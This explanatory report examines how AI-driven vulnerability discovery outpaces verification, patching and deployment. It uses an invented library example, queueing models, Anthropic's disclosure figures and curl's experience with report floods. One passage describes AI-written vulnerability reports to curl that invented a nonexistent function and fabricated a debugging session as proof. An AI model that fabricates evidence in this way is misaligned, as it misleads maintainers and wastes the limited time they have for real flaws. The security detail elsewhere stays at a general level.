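# When automated discovery of flaws outpaces the capacity to fix them

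## What happens between finding a flaw and fixing it?

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to do something the owner did not allow. AI models now find vulnerabilities far faster than people can check them, repair them and install the repairs, so more and more known flaws remain open to attack.

An invented example shows how much work lies between finding a flaw and fixing it. Larkpix is a free code library that opens image files. It has two volunteer maintainers, who look after the project and decide which changes enter it. A web shop, the supplier of a hospital's records system and a manufacturer of office printers all use Larkpix in their products. Larkpix reserves memory for a picture based on the width stated at the top of the file, but it never checks that the rest of the file fits in that memory. An attacker who uploads a picture with a false width can make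 the program write past the reserved space, which at the least crashes the server and at worst lets the attacker run their own code on it.

### Before the maintainers hear of it

The process starts with a candidate, a suspected flaw that nobody has tested. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, produces candidates. The model first ranks the files in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely each is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then work in parallel, each on a different file, with a prompt that essentially asks them to find a vulnerability. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the worst of them cost under $50, but the relevant figure is the cost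 of the whole search because nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

The next step is to reproduce the flaw. A person or program has to build a picture with a false width and feed it to a running copy of Larkpix to see what happens. That picture is called a proof of concept. For a memory error, the check is nearly automatic, because a standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a program accesses memory outside its bounds. A model can often find and reproduce such a flaw in a single run. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that earlier models that only read Firefox's code raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. The newer systems write and run their own test cases, and discard what they cannot reproduce.

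Logic errors are harder. Suppose a fault in Larkpix let one customer open another customer's pictures. No tool would raise an alarm, so someone would have to know who is supposed to see which pictures. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that authorisation errors in general depend on what a particular application is for.

Even a reproduced bug may not be a vulnerability, because it may be of no use to an attacker. Early in 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports about Firefox. Carlini and colleagues count all of them as true positives, while Pesoli and colleagues put the accepted share at 19.6%, since only 22 counted as vulnerabilities. Both figures can be correct. Precision, the share of findings that prove to be real, depends on whether the checker counts bugs or vulnerabilities.

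Somebody also has to remove duplicates. Two copies of the model may start from different files and find the same missing check, or someone else may have already reported it. Finders also miss duplicates among their own findings. In November 2026, Anthropic (2026) lowered three totals on its public dashboard, including the number of findings reported to maintainers, partly because many turned out to be duplicates of its other findings.

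### What the maintainers do

The finder now writes privately to the two volunteers. Under coordinated disclosure, a finder tells the maintainer first and publishes the details only once the flaw is fixed or a set period, commonly 90 days, has passed. Some organisations also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reports. Google's paid out more than $17 million in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Larkpix has no money for a bug bounty.

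AI has made it easier to write reports of flaws, whether or not the reports are true. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, asks people who report flaws for a working proof of concept and a suggested fix. It also warns about proofs that copy a piece of a project's code into a separate program and attack the copy, which doesn't show that the project itself is vulnerable.

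Triage means deciding whether a finding is real, how much it matters and when, if ever, to act on it. A Larkpix volunteer has to work out whether a stranger can supply the picture, which versions contain the fault and what a change might break. CNCF estimates that this takes hours to days for each report, and a false report can take as long as a true one. Models can help with a first pass, but the maintainers are still responsible for the decision.

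Part of that decision is a severity rating. Mozilla rates a flaw high if ordinary behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger it, moderate if the victim would have to take unusual and complex steps, and low if it is a nuisance such as a safe crash. It reserves "critical" for flaws that are technically the same as high ones but are already public or under attack. Many organisations instead use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores flaws from 0 to 10. A high rating does not mean anyone has built a working attack. Mozilla generally does not try to build one, because it assumes that with enough effort an attacker could exploit any memory error of this kind. It spends the time finding and fixing more of them.

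The Larkpix flaw is rated high, and the patch is a single added comparison that a model can draft. In *SoK*, a survey of what AI systems have done on real software, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) find that by October 2025 agents were writing security fixes without human intervention and maintainers were merging them. But a patch has to remove the cause of the flaw without breaking the software, and passing the tests does not prove that it does. In an earlier study they cite, about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the flaw.

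Then the volunteers test the change and release it. Some users still run last year's version of Larkpix, so the volunteers also have to adapt the fix to that older code (programmers call this backporting). *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that this kind of work is the expensive part of repair: tracing what else a change affects, guarding against new faults, backporting, scheduling releases and waiting for customers to upgrade. If so, cheaper patch writing will not help much. Sistany concedes that no published breakdown of costs settles the matter, and backporting may not stay expensive for long, since Lbath and colleagues report that Linux kernel maintainers merged backports written by an AI agent.

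Getting from a report to a released fix certainly takes much longer than typing the code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, gave two weeks as the average time to patch a serious flaw that the company's model had found. That average can only cover flaws that had been patched, which were then a small minority. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to release for the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and passes them to the software's makers. For flaws that the makers fixed, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016. Large projects can move faster by using more people. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort in the spring of 2026, while others triaged bugs, tested fixes and managed releases.

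### After the release

Once a fix is out, the details normally become public. One of the organisations that work with the CVE Program publishes a CVE record, an entry with a standard identifier for one disclosed vulnerability. These records are meant to let professionals be sure they are discussing the same issue, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. The record usually reaches the US National Vulnerability Database within an hour. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs that database and enriches records by adding a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected products. Until April 2026 NIST aimed to enrich every record, but it now enriches only those that meet set criteria.

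The released fix has not yet changed any user's machine. Operators still have to deploy it, which means installing it on the machines that run the software. The web shop updates Larkpix the same evening. The hospital has to wait for its supplier to ship a version of the records system that includes the new Larkpix, then test that version and find a quiet night to install it. The printers may never get the fix. Thomas Ptacek, a veteran of the field, observes in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that browsers and phones update themselves, but that for much other equipment someone has to drive to the site and press a button. Lbath and colleagues note that even for ordinary software on company computers, a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of machines. They do not rate AI systems on deployment because that stage offers no comparable way to check individual results.

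During that wait, anyone can compare the old and new versions of Larkpix and see which check was missing. In demonstrations, AI models have built working attacks from public fixes within hours. If real attacks follow, the US cyber agency CISA may add the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* dates the catalogue to 2021, when CISA also ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set deadlines. Under a June 2026 directive, CISA (2026) weighs a flaw's KEV status along with the machine's exposure, whether attackers can automate the attack, and the technical damage it would cause.

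### When skilled attention was scarce

These procedures took shape when finding a serious flaw required rare skill. Ptacek argues that "a scarcity of elite attention" protected software alongside its technical defences. People with that skill chose targets that offered money and prestige. In 2024, as Pesoli and colleagues recount, the broker Crowdfense reportedly offered between $5 million and $7 million for previously unknown iPhone flaws. Such experts had little reason to spend a week on Larkpix. Their scarcity protected obscure software from attackers and kept confirmed findings arriving at a pace that a few maintainers could handle. Automated testing tools had been producing crashes in bulk for years, but it still took an expert to demonstrate that a crash revealed a vulnerability.

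Coordinated disclosure also relies on discoveries being rare. Keeping a flaw private for 90 days makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that others rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held, unpatched flaws in a year.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. Instead of releasing it to the public, the company gave selected organisations access for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners, and says that over 40 further organisations received access and that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By late May more than ten thousand serious flaws had been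 found, and Anthropic wrote that progress was now limited by verifying, disclosing and patching vulnerabilities rather than by finding them. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, and in October Anthropic began moving members into a broader scheme for security professionals. Lbath and colleagues date the first discovery of real flaws without human intervention to mid-2025, before Mythos Preview, and find that by October 2026 models anyone can download had expert precision.

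### Three shortages

"We cannot keep up" can describe a shortage of people to check findings, to repair flaws or to deploy fixes. When checking falls short, reports pile up without being confirmed or dismissed. When repair falls short, confirmed findings wait for action, which is a backlog in the strict sense. When deployment falls short, operators have not installed fixes that are already finished. Paying a security firm to sort the Larkpix volunteers' inbox would help with checking but not with the printers.

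Easing a backlog at one stage can also overload the next. CNCF saw many findings waiting in triage in Kubernetes, a large and well-organised project. The development and release of fixes was also starting to back up, and CNCF expected the same at each later stage.

Checking reports can cost as much as the search that produced them. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that validating the 112 Firefox reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, assuming each takes an expert half an hour to two hours at $100 to $250 an hour. They assume the model would cost $5,000 to $20,000 for a campaign of that size. None of these hours or prices were measured, so the estimate shows only that the two costs can be of similar size.

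People most often confuse repair with deployment. According to figures from the telecoms company Verizon, reported by Sistany, organisations had fully remediated only 26% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue in 2025, with a median of 43 days to full resolution. These figures describe operators dealing with published flaws, so they are not evidence that programmers write fixes too slowly. Sistany also warns against using them to measure how many known flaws a vendor leaves in a new release. Remediation coverage, the number of confirmed findings fixed divided by the number confirmed, therefore needs a stated time and scope. On the day of the Larkpix release, the volunteers' coverage for this flaw is one out of one, while the hospital's is zero out of one. Blocking picture uploads would not raise the hospital's coverage, because the flaw would still be on its machines.

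### The same stages in medicine and banking

Drug safety monitoring follows a similar sequence. Suppose a doctor reports that a patient fainted after starting a new medicine. People faint for many reasons, and the patient's pharmacist may have reported the same episode, so specialists at the regulator or the manufacturer look for patterns across many reports. They call a pattern a signal if it suggests a new or changed link between a medicine and a harm and deserves investigation. Investigators then examine case histories and other studies. If the link holds up, the manufacturer changes the label, which gives official information on how to use the medicine. Prescribers then have to learn of the change and act on it. Checking is harder here than in software because investigators can't repeat a patient's episode the way a programmer reruns a test case.

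In banking, the stages follow two paths. Monitoring software raises an alert about a transaction, and an analyst either dismisses it or prepares a suspicious activity report, which the bank must file with the authorities when it suspects crime. Nothing is corrected until an investigator takes up the report. Bank examiners look for weaknesses in the bank itself, such as monitoring software that misses a class of payments. They can make a supervisory finding, which formally tells the bank to correct the weakness. The bank then has to change its systems or procedures and put the change into use in every affected branch and department.

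## Why do backlogs grow when findings become cheap?

A backlog grows each month by the number of confirmed flaws that arrive minus the number that maintainers fix. Suppose a team can fix 20 flaws a month. If 25 arrive, the team falls 5 further behind every month, or 60 in a year. Automated searches increase the number of flaws that arrive but do little to increase the number the team can fix, which depends mostly on how many people know the code and how many hours they have.

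### Waiting near the limit

A backlog forms well before arrivals reach 20, because flaws don't turn up evenly and some take much longer to fix than others. In a quiet week the team runs out of flaws to fix, and it can't save the spare hours for a week when eight reports arrive.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, quantifies this. Its simplest model, M/M/1, assumes that jobs arrive at random, that the time each job takes varies at random around an average, and that a single server, here the whole team, handles them one at a time. If λ flaws arrive in an average month and the team can fix μ, a flaw stays open for 1/(μ − λ) months on average. With 15 arrivals and a capacity of 20, that is a fifth of a month, or about 6 days. With 19 arrivals, about a quarter more, it is a whole month, five times as long.

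| Flaws arriving per month (capacity 20) | Average time open | Average number open |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 days | 3 |
| 18 | 15 days | 9 |
| 19 | 30 days | 19 |
| 25 | keeps rising | grows by 60 a year |

The last column comes from Little's law: the average number of open flaws equals the average number arriving per month times the average number of months each stays open. If 19 flaws arrive each month and stay open for a month on average, an average of 19 are open at a time. Unlike the M/M/1 formula, Little's law doesn't depend on how random the arrivals are, only on the queue's averages settling down, so an outsider can use it on a real project. If a project has held steady at 120 open flaws while taking in and fixing 20 a month, its flaws stay open for six months on average.

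With 25 arrivals a month, the averages keep rising. After a year 60 flaws are open, and if the team works in order of arrival, a new one waits about three months. After two years it waits about six. Fixing urgent flaws first would shorten their wait, but it wouldn't increase the number of flaws fixed each month.

When findings arrive almost as fast as a team can fix them, a small increase in capacity shortens the wait considerably. With 19 arrivals a month, going from 20 fixes a month to 21 halves the average wait. With 25 arrivals a month, the same increase only slows the backlog's growth from 60 findings a year to 48.

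### Checking uses up repair time

So far we have counted only real flaws as arrivals, but somebody has to sort these from the false reports. Pesoli and colleagues divide the total checking time by the number of real flaws. The checking time per real flaw is therefore the time per check divided by the precision, which is the share of reports that are real.

Precision, the share of reports that describe real flaws, varies widely. Lbath and colleagues put the share of reports to curl, an open-source tool for transferring data, that were confirmed in 2025 at about 5%. In the same year, maintainers confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by RepoAudit, an AI agent that audits code. If each check takes 3 hours, finding one real flaw takes 60 hours of checking at 5% precision and a little over 3 hours at 94%.

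The same people often do the checking and the fixing. Suppose a team has 180 hours a month for both, and each confirmed flaw takes 6 hours to fix. If 94% of reports are real, the team can check and fix about 20 flaws a month. If only 5% are real, it can fix fewer than three. A large increase in false reports can therefore create a backlog of real flaws even if real flaws keep arriving at the same rate.

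More precise reports waste less of the team's time, but they don't shrink the backlog, because more of them describe real flaws that need fixing. A hundred reports take 300 hours to check whatever their quality. At 5% precision, that leaves the team with 5 flaws to fix, and at 94% it leaves 94.

### A pool that refills

How long an overload lasts depends on how many flaws are still waiting to be found. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this for an organisation with many connected computer systems, each with a pool of hidden flaws. New code, updates and configuration changes add to the pool, and discovery shrinks it. Rewriting or retiring old code can also shrink it by removing flaws nobody knew about.

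In the model, finders discover flaws at a rate proportional to the number left, and AI multiplies that rate by an acceleration factor *k*. Some fraction of the discoveries need action and join the repair queue. The critical acceleration factor is the value of *k* at which flaws join the queue as fast as they can be fixed. It equals repair capacity divided by the arrival rate before AI. For a team that can fix 20 flaws a month and used to receive 15, the critical factor is 20/15, or about 1.33, so a search that is a third faster uses up all the team's spare capacity.

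That threshold applies only while the pool stays about the same size. Suppose, in an invented example, that the pool holds 1,000 flaws, finders discover 1.5% of them a month, and new code adds 15 a month. The pool stays the same size, and the team can keep up with the 15 flaws found each month. Then AI makes the search ten times faster. Discoveries jump to about 150 a month, then fall as the pool shrinks. They drop below 20 a month after about 22 months and eventually return to 15, because finders can't keep discovering flaws faster than programmers add them.

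By the time arrivals drop below 20, the backlog has reached about 760. As arrivals settle at 15, the team has only 5 fixes a month to spare, so it clears the last of the backlog 15 years after the search sped up. If it had doubled its capacity to 40 at the start, it would have needed about three years.

The problem is worse if new code adds 25 flaws a month. The backlog then keeps growing at any search speed, because in the long run more flaws arrive than the team can fix. Such a team may well have seemed to keep up before AI, because finders were turning up only 15 of its flaws a month and the other 10 stayed hidden.

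The lower cost of finding flaws could also slow the rate at which backlogs refill. Sistany reports an argument by the computer scientist Adam Chlipala that it lets developers scan their own code before they ship it. A flaw caught at that stage never reaches users and needs no disclosure or backporting, though someone still has to fix it.

### How overload could spread

Faghani adds three ways in which a long queue could make an organisation less safe. The first is that triage gets worse under load. The model sets triage quality at 1 while arrivals stay within what the staff can sort, and lowers it as arrivals exceed that limit. With the sensitivity setting at 1, arrivals at twice the limit halve the quality. Dangerous flaws then wait behind trivial ones. To represent this, the model divides exposure by triage quality, so halving the quality doubles the exposure.

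The second effect is that flaws can stay dangerous for longer. A flaw is dangerous from the day attackers can exploit it reliably until the day someone repairs it. If repair takes 30 days and building an attack takes 20, the dangerous period is 10 days. If AI cuts the time to build an attack to 5 days, the dangerous period grows to 25 days, even though repair still takes 30.

Finally, an attacker who controls one system can use shared passwords or trusted connections to reach its neighbours. In the model, a neighbour with more unfixed flaws is easier to take over. At Faghani's default setting, a system with one unfixed flaw has a susceptibility of 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a system with three has 0.81. As in an epidemic, a small outbreak dies away if defenders clean up compromised systems faster than the attack can spread, and otherwise it grows. Backlogs lower the threshold for an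 outbreak to grow, while segmentation, which means restricting the connections between systems, raises it.

Faghani tested this in a simulation of 260 systems over 70 time steps. The systems formed three kinds of network: random, "small-world" (mostly local links with a few shortcuts) and "scale-free" (a few hubs with very many links). Discovery ran at one to ten times its normal speed, and each combination was run 24 times. Backlogs and compromises both grew as discovery sped up, and the random networks did best.

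A further set of 32 runs compared defences on the scale-free network with discovery at eight times normal speed. The options were doubling repair capacity, segmentation (cutting the strength of every connection by 60%), and both together. In the results table, doubling repair capacity worked better than segmentation, although the paper's abstract says that in networks with dominant hubs, segmentation "can reduce propagated compromise more effectively than remediation speed alone." The risk score, which weights compromised systems by their importance, was 0.66 with doubled repair capacity, 0.83 with segmentation, and 0.62 with both. On a separate measure of how far the attack spread, the score was 0.84 with no added defence, 0.79 with segmentation, and 0.59 with doubled repair capacity. The margins of error are around 0.01, so chance doesn't explain the gap between segmentation and repair.

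This doesn't mean extra repair capacity is better value for money, because doubling a repair team and cutting connections by 60% differ in cost, and the simulation doesn't include either cost. The ranking might also differ in a slower attack. In these runs, even with defences in place, the attack took over a fifth of the network, weighted by importance, within about two and a half of the 70 steps.

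None of the model's settings come from a real organisation. Faghani calls the study synthetic and says the results show how the model behaves, not how likely a real compromise is. Most organisations could not directly observe the setting that links backlog to susceptibility, but a company could estimate others, such as repair capacity, from its own records of how quickly it closes tickets. For now, the refilling pool and the critical acceleration factor are useful for reasoning about a backlog, but organisations shouldn't base budgets on the risk scores.

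### Do flaws run out?

The invented team's surge ended because its pool of 1,000 flaws was small enough to drain. If the pool had held a million flaws and the team had still started with 15 discoveries a month, arrivals would have jumped to 150 a month and stayed close to that for decades. Nobody can count the flaws in a pool directly. *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse* (2026), by Alex Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, calls the number of vulnerabilities in a code base one of the most important and hardest questions in security engineering.

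In *Should U.S. Hackers Fix Cybersecurity Holes or Exploit Them?*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2014) considered whether US intelligence agencies should disclose the flaws they find or keep them for attacks. He thought the answer depended on whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Each fix removes a noticeable share of what attackers could use if flaws are sparse, but barely slows attackers if flaws are plentiful, because attackers and defenders will mostly find different ones. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but unevenly spread, with some much easier to find than others. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for two years before two researchers found it independently within two days of each other.

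Eric Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) had already drawn an uncomfortable conclusion from the plentiful case. Publishing a fix invites attacks on every machine that hasn't installed it. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker finds the same flaw, in which case there is a period of secret attacks followed by the public ones. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected damage only if

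chance of rediscovery × (secret damage + public damage) > public damage.

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw does more good than harm only if the chance of its rediscovery is above two thirds. When the supply of flaws is almost endless, that chance is close to zero, so disclosure does more harm than good. Rescorla thought that disclosure might not be worthwhile even if the number of flaws were slowly falling, because most people would rather suffer a given amount of damage later than now.

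He then checked a public database of vulnerabilities to see whether discoveries were slowing down, as they should if the pool is shrinking. He found no statistically significant slowdown in any of four programs: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline. Using assumptions that favoured depletion, he estimated that the pool would halve in roughly three years at the fastest (the paper gives 2.5 years in one place and 3.5 in another), but he could not rule out that there was no depletion at all.

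*Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tested that result with better data. Rescorla's database often omitted older versions of a program that contained the same flaw, which made it hard to tell how old the flaw was. Ozment and Schechter dated each flaw in the operating system OpenBSD by examining the source code by hand. Over seven and a half years, reports of flaws that had been in the code from the start of the study fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Their best-fitting model estimated that about 68% of those original flaws had already been found.

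This is the better evidence on whether old code can improve, but it covers a single project whose developers cared unusually strongly about security. Even there, it took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws that came to light. Later versions also introduced new flaws, which made up 53 of the 140 reported during the study. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026), which argues that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible, accepts that mature code improves but says new code keeps adding flaws.

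Another weakness of both studies is that they count reports without measuring search effort. Reports can fall because hunters have lost interest, or hold steady because more hunters are searching a shrinking pool of flaws. AI makes this problem much worse because it has greatly increased the amount of searching. Reports would likely surge at first whether flaws are sparse or plentiful. Stronger evidence that flaws are running out would be a fall in discoveries in old, unchanged code while search effort stayed the same.

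That fall had not appeared by the autumn of 2026. In April, Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, reported in *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026) that the project's bug fixes had not started to decline. He warned that a single project is very weak evidence. Lbath and colleagues saw no sign that flaws were running out in public records through October, when new CVE records were still rising. They note that some practitioners still expect the surge to end once AI has swept the existing code. It may be too early to tell. In the invented example, arrivals take almost two years to come down.

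Rescorla's case for leaving flaws alone looks weaker now, however large the pool of flaws. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so two people rarely find the same one in a large pool. Ozment (2005) had already disputed that with data on rediscovery. With AI, many people can run similar models on the same code, and they will probably find many of the same flaws. Lbath and colleagues describe three parties reporting the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks in October 2026. Rescorla also limited his argument to the routine publication of familiar kinds of flaws, and wrote that automatic discovery might well be worthwhile.

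The size of the pool matters more for what maintainers should do about the backlog. If the pool is small and refills slowly, temporary help can clear the backlog. The invented team could double its capacity for three years and then go back to normal. If the pool is vast, or new code refills it faster than the team can repair flaws, temporary help only postpones the problem. The project then has to raise its capacity permanently, ship fewer new flaws, remove whole classes of flaw at once, or choose which findings to leave unfixed. Which case applies may differ from one project to the next. A small library like Larkpix that hardly changes could run out of flaws that AI can find, while a product that ships new code every week never does.

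## What are software maintainers receiving, and how do they filter it?

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its Claude models find in open-source software, tracking them from first suspicion to finished patch. The count as of 2 November 2026 follows.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
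| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports went through the outside firms, so the table's rows are not successive stages of one process. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 straight to maintainers, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, and it warns that these may include false alarms. In total, the reports went to 680 projects, an average of about 7.5 each.

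The firms had therefore confirmed up to 4,147 findings that Anthropic had not yet reported. Some are duplicates of flaws the maintainers already know about, but Anthropic says that many are real bugs it lacks the capacity to report. This backlog doesn't appear in any project's own records. Roughly 28,000 further candidates had not gone to either a firm or a maintainer.

### Reading the totals

The firms judged 94.2% of the findings they reviewed to be real. The share among all 37,966 candidates could be quite different, because Anthropic gives priority to findings that look serious. The 94.2% also includes bugs that others had already reported and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

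Severity ratings need similar care. The firms gave the same rating as Claude in 88% of 1,868 cases, but they agreed with only 170 (56%) of its 302 critical ratings.

Maintainers had patched 12% of the reported flaws. That is a poor guide to how many they will eventually fix, because some reports were only days old. The list includes serious flaws that Anthropic logged on 31 October and had reported by 2 November. The share of reports patched within 90 days would be more informative. A single rate also combines checked and unchecked reports, which maintainers may not fix equally often. "Acknowledged" means only that a maintainer replied, and some maintainers release a fix without replying.

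The backlog has grown since Anthropic launched the dashboard in May. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity counted 23,019 candidates and 1,596 reports at that time. By November the number of reports had more than tripled, even though Anthropic had removed many duplicates from the total. Meanwhile the number of unreported candidates, including those the firms had rejected, rose from about 21,400 to 32,900. Progress on patches is harder to measure. The early dashboard showed 27 fixed findings, while the accompanying announcement mentioned 88 published advisories.

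Garrity expected other people to find many of the same flaws before Anthropic reported them, and some already had. In several cases, a patch seems to have come out before Anthropic's report. The security company Aisle found a flaw in OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

### What curl received

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025) that the project's security team had seven members and received three or four reports a week. Assessing a report took anywhere from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people.

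Many reports that year were fabricated. Stenberg examines one in his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function named in the report didn't exist, the crash never happened, and the AI had invented the debugging session offered as proof. curl stopped paying bounties for valid reports on 1 February 2026, and the team waited to see whether that would be enough.

By spring, the fake reports had almost disappeared, but the total number of reports had risen. In April, *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the volume at about double the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, up from about 5% in 2025. People clearly didn't need a bounty to keep sending reports, but it's hard to say how much ending it improved the confirmation rate, because the models were improving at the same time.

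Better reports made the curl team's work harder, because the team can quickly dismiss a report about a function that doesn't exist but has to investigate a plausible one properly. In late May, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that curl was receiving more than one report a day. Besides checking and fixing each flaw, he had to find out when it had entered the code, write an advisory and keep in touch with the finder. He was spending almost all his days on this, and his wife raised concerns about his working hours for the first time.

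In July the curl team stopped accepting reports except from customers with paid support contracts, as Stenberg had announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026). In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), he called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. No emergency came up, but he didn't yet know whether attackers had benefited, and he expected many postponed reports in August.

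For a stretch in October, about ten new reports arrived each day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* of 24 October 2026. Even at three hours per report, that would occupy nearly four people full-time before anyone fixed anything.

The most detailed figures come from November. After curl signed up for OSS-Scanner, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source projects, its maintainers received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that they confirmed five, or 11%, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining claim was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

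Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, which is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard. But the scanner was bad at judging which bugs mattered for security. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, compared with about 43% of the reports curl had received earlier in the year. Part of the difference may be because curl had recently become stricter about what it accepts as a low-severity vulnerability. These percentages don't measure duplicates, which Stenberg lists among curl's problems because many people run the same tools. He gives no rate for them.

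Most reports that curl receives are minor, but in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw that curl rated high, only the third since 2021. According to *Daniel's week* of 16 October 2026, someone then proved that an attacker could use the flaw to run their own code, though only after a long series of bad luck for the victim. curl brought its next release forward to fix it. If the maintainers had rejected every report written with AI, as some people urge them to, they would have missed this one. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that AI played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months.

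curl may not be typical, because people have examined its code unusually closely for decades. Maintainers from the Linux kernel, Firefox and more than twenty other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they were seeing the same trend, but the poll didn't measure how many reports they received or how many were valid. Some projects clearly have worse flaws. Anthropic's dashboard lists two in the Linux kernel that let someone with an ordinary account gain higher privileges. It also lists thirteen CVE records for wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections, including one for a critical flaw that let attackers forge certificates.

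### Asking finders to do more

A report costs far more to handle than to produce. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate from Contrast Security, which sells software security tools. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them would cost $128,000 if each took an engineer half an hour. Many projects now try to have the people who report flaws do some of that work.

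Maintainers can filter reports by publishing a threat model, a document that sets out which attacks a project tries to withstand. CNCF recommends including the kinds of bug that people often report but that aren't vulnerabilities. For instance, if only an administrator can run a program, its ability to do what an administrator can do isn't a vulnerability. The maintainers have to write the document and keep it current, although an AI model can help. Finders can then give the document to their scanners, and maintainers can use an AI model to check which part of the threat model a newly reported bug would violate.

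A threat model based on a wrong assumption can also exclude real vulnerabilities. Suppose the Larkpix volunteers declare that their library only opens pictures from trusted sources. A finder who follows the rules won't report the false-width flaw, even though the web shop lets strangers upload pictures. CNCF asks finders who disagree with a threat model to start a discussion about it instead of filing a report.

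curl has tried to raise its threshold directly. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, wants to reject more reports that depend on combinations of options no real application would use. The team considered dismissing all low-severity flaws but decided it couldn't. The CVE Program has an appeals process, so if curl refused to issue a record for a real vulnerability, someone else would issue it.

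Requiring a working demonstration is a good way to filter out made-up flaws, since nobody can reproduce a crash that never happened. GitHub introduced this requirement for its own bounty programme in May 2026. The finder has to do the extra work, but AI has made it easy. Stenberg says that building a demonstration used to be a complicated part of reporting and is now "just a prompt or two." The requirement therefore limits the number of reports less than it once did.

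Requiring a demonstration can also exclude flaws that a finder can't safely or legally demonstrate. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) describes the case of GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked passwords and keys. GitGuardian reported leaked private keys, but the people checking its reports closed them because it hadn't proved that an attacker could use the keys. To prove that, GitGuardian would have had to carry out an attack. CNCF is more lenient and gives reports without a demonstration low priority instead of automatically rejecting them.

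Suggested fixes, which CNCF also asks for, save curl less work than one might expect. A few of the patches that came with the 45 OSS-Scanner findings were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick anyway. A project that required a patch with every report would lose reports from people who can demonstrate a flaw but don't know the code well enough to fix it. It would also lose reports of flaws in a program's basic design, which may have no small fix.

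### Limiting who reports, and when

Other filters look at the person instead of the report. Oyama and colleagues list several that companies and projects have adopted:

- Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs, blocks reports from new researchers who have no track record on HackerOne, a website that handles reports and bounties.
- Immunefi, another bounty platform, allows newcomers one report every 24 hours until they earn their first payment.
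- Cantina, which also runs bounties, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam.

These rules mostly burden honest newcomers, although a deposit also ties up an experienced researcher's money. Maintainers may lose reports from people who have found their first serious flaw. That loss probably matters more than it used to, because AI lets people with little expertise find real vulnerabilities.

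Since 26 October, curl has asked people to post low- and medium-severity reports in its public issue tracker, where anyone can help assess them or write a fix. Stenberg doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hopes more people will share it. Users face some extra risk because attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is out. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws, and he thinks finders are unlikely to mistake a serious flaw for a minor one because they almost never understate a problem. By late November many newcomers were contributing code, though *Daniel's week* of 21 November 2026 notes that Stenberg was spending more of his own time reviewing it.

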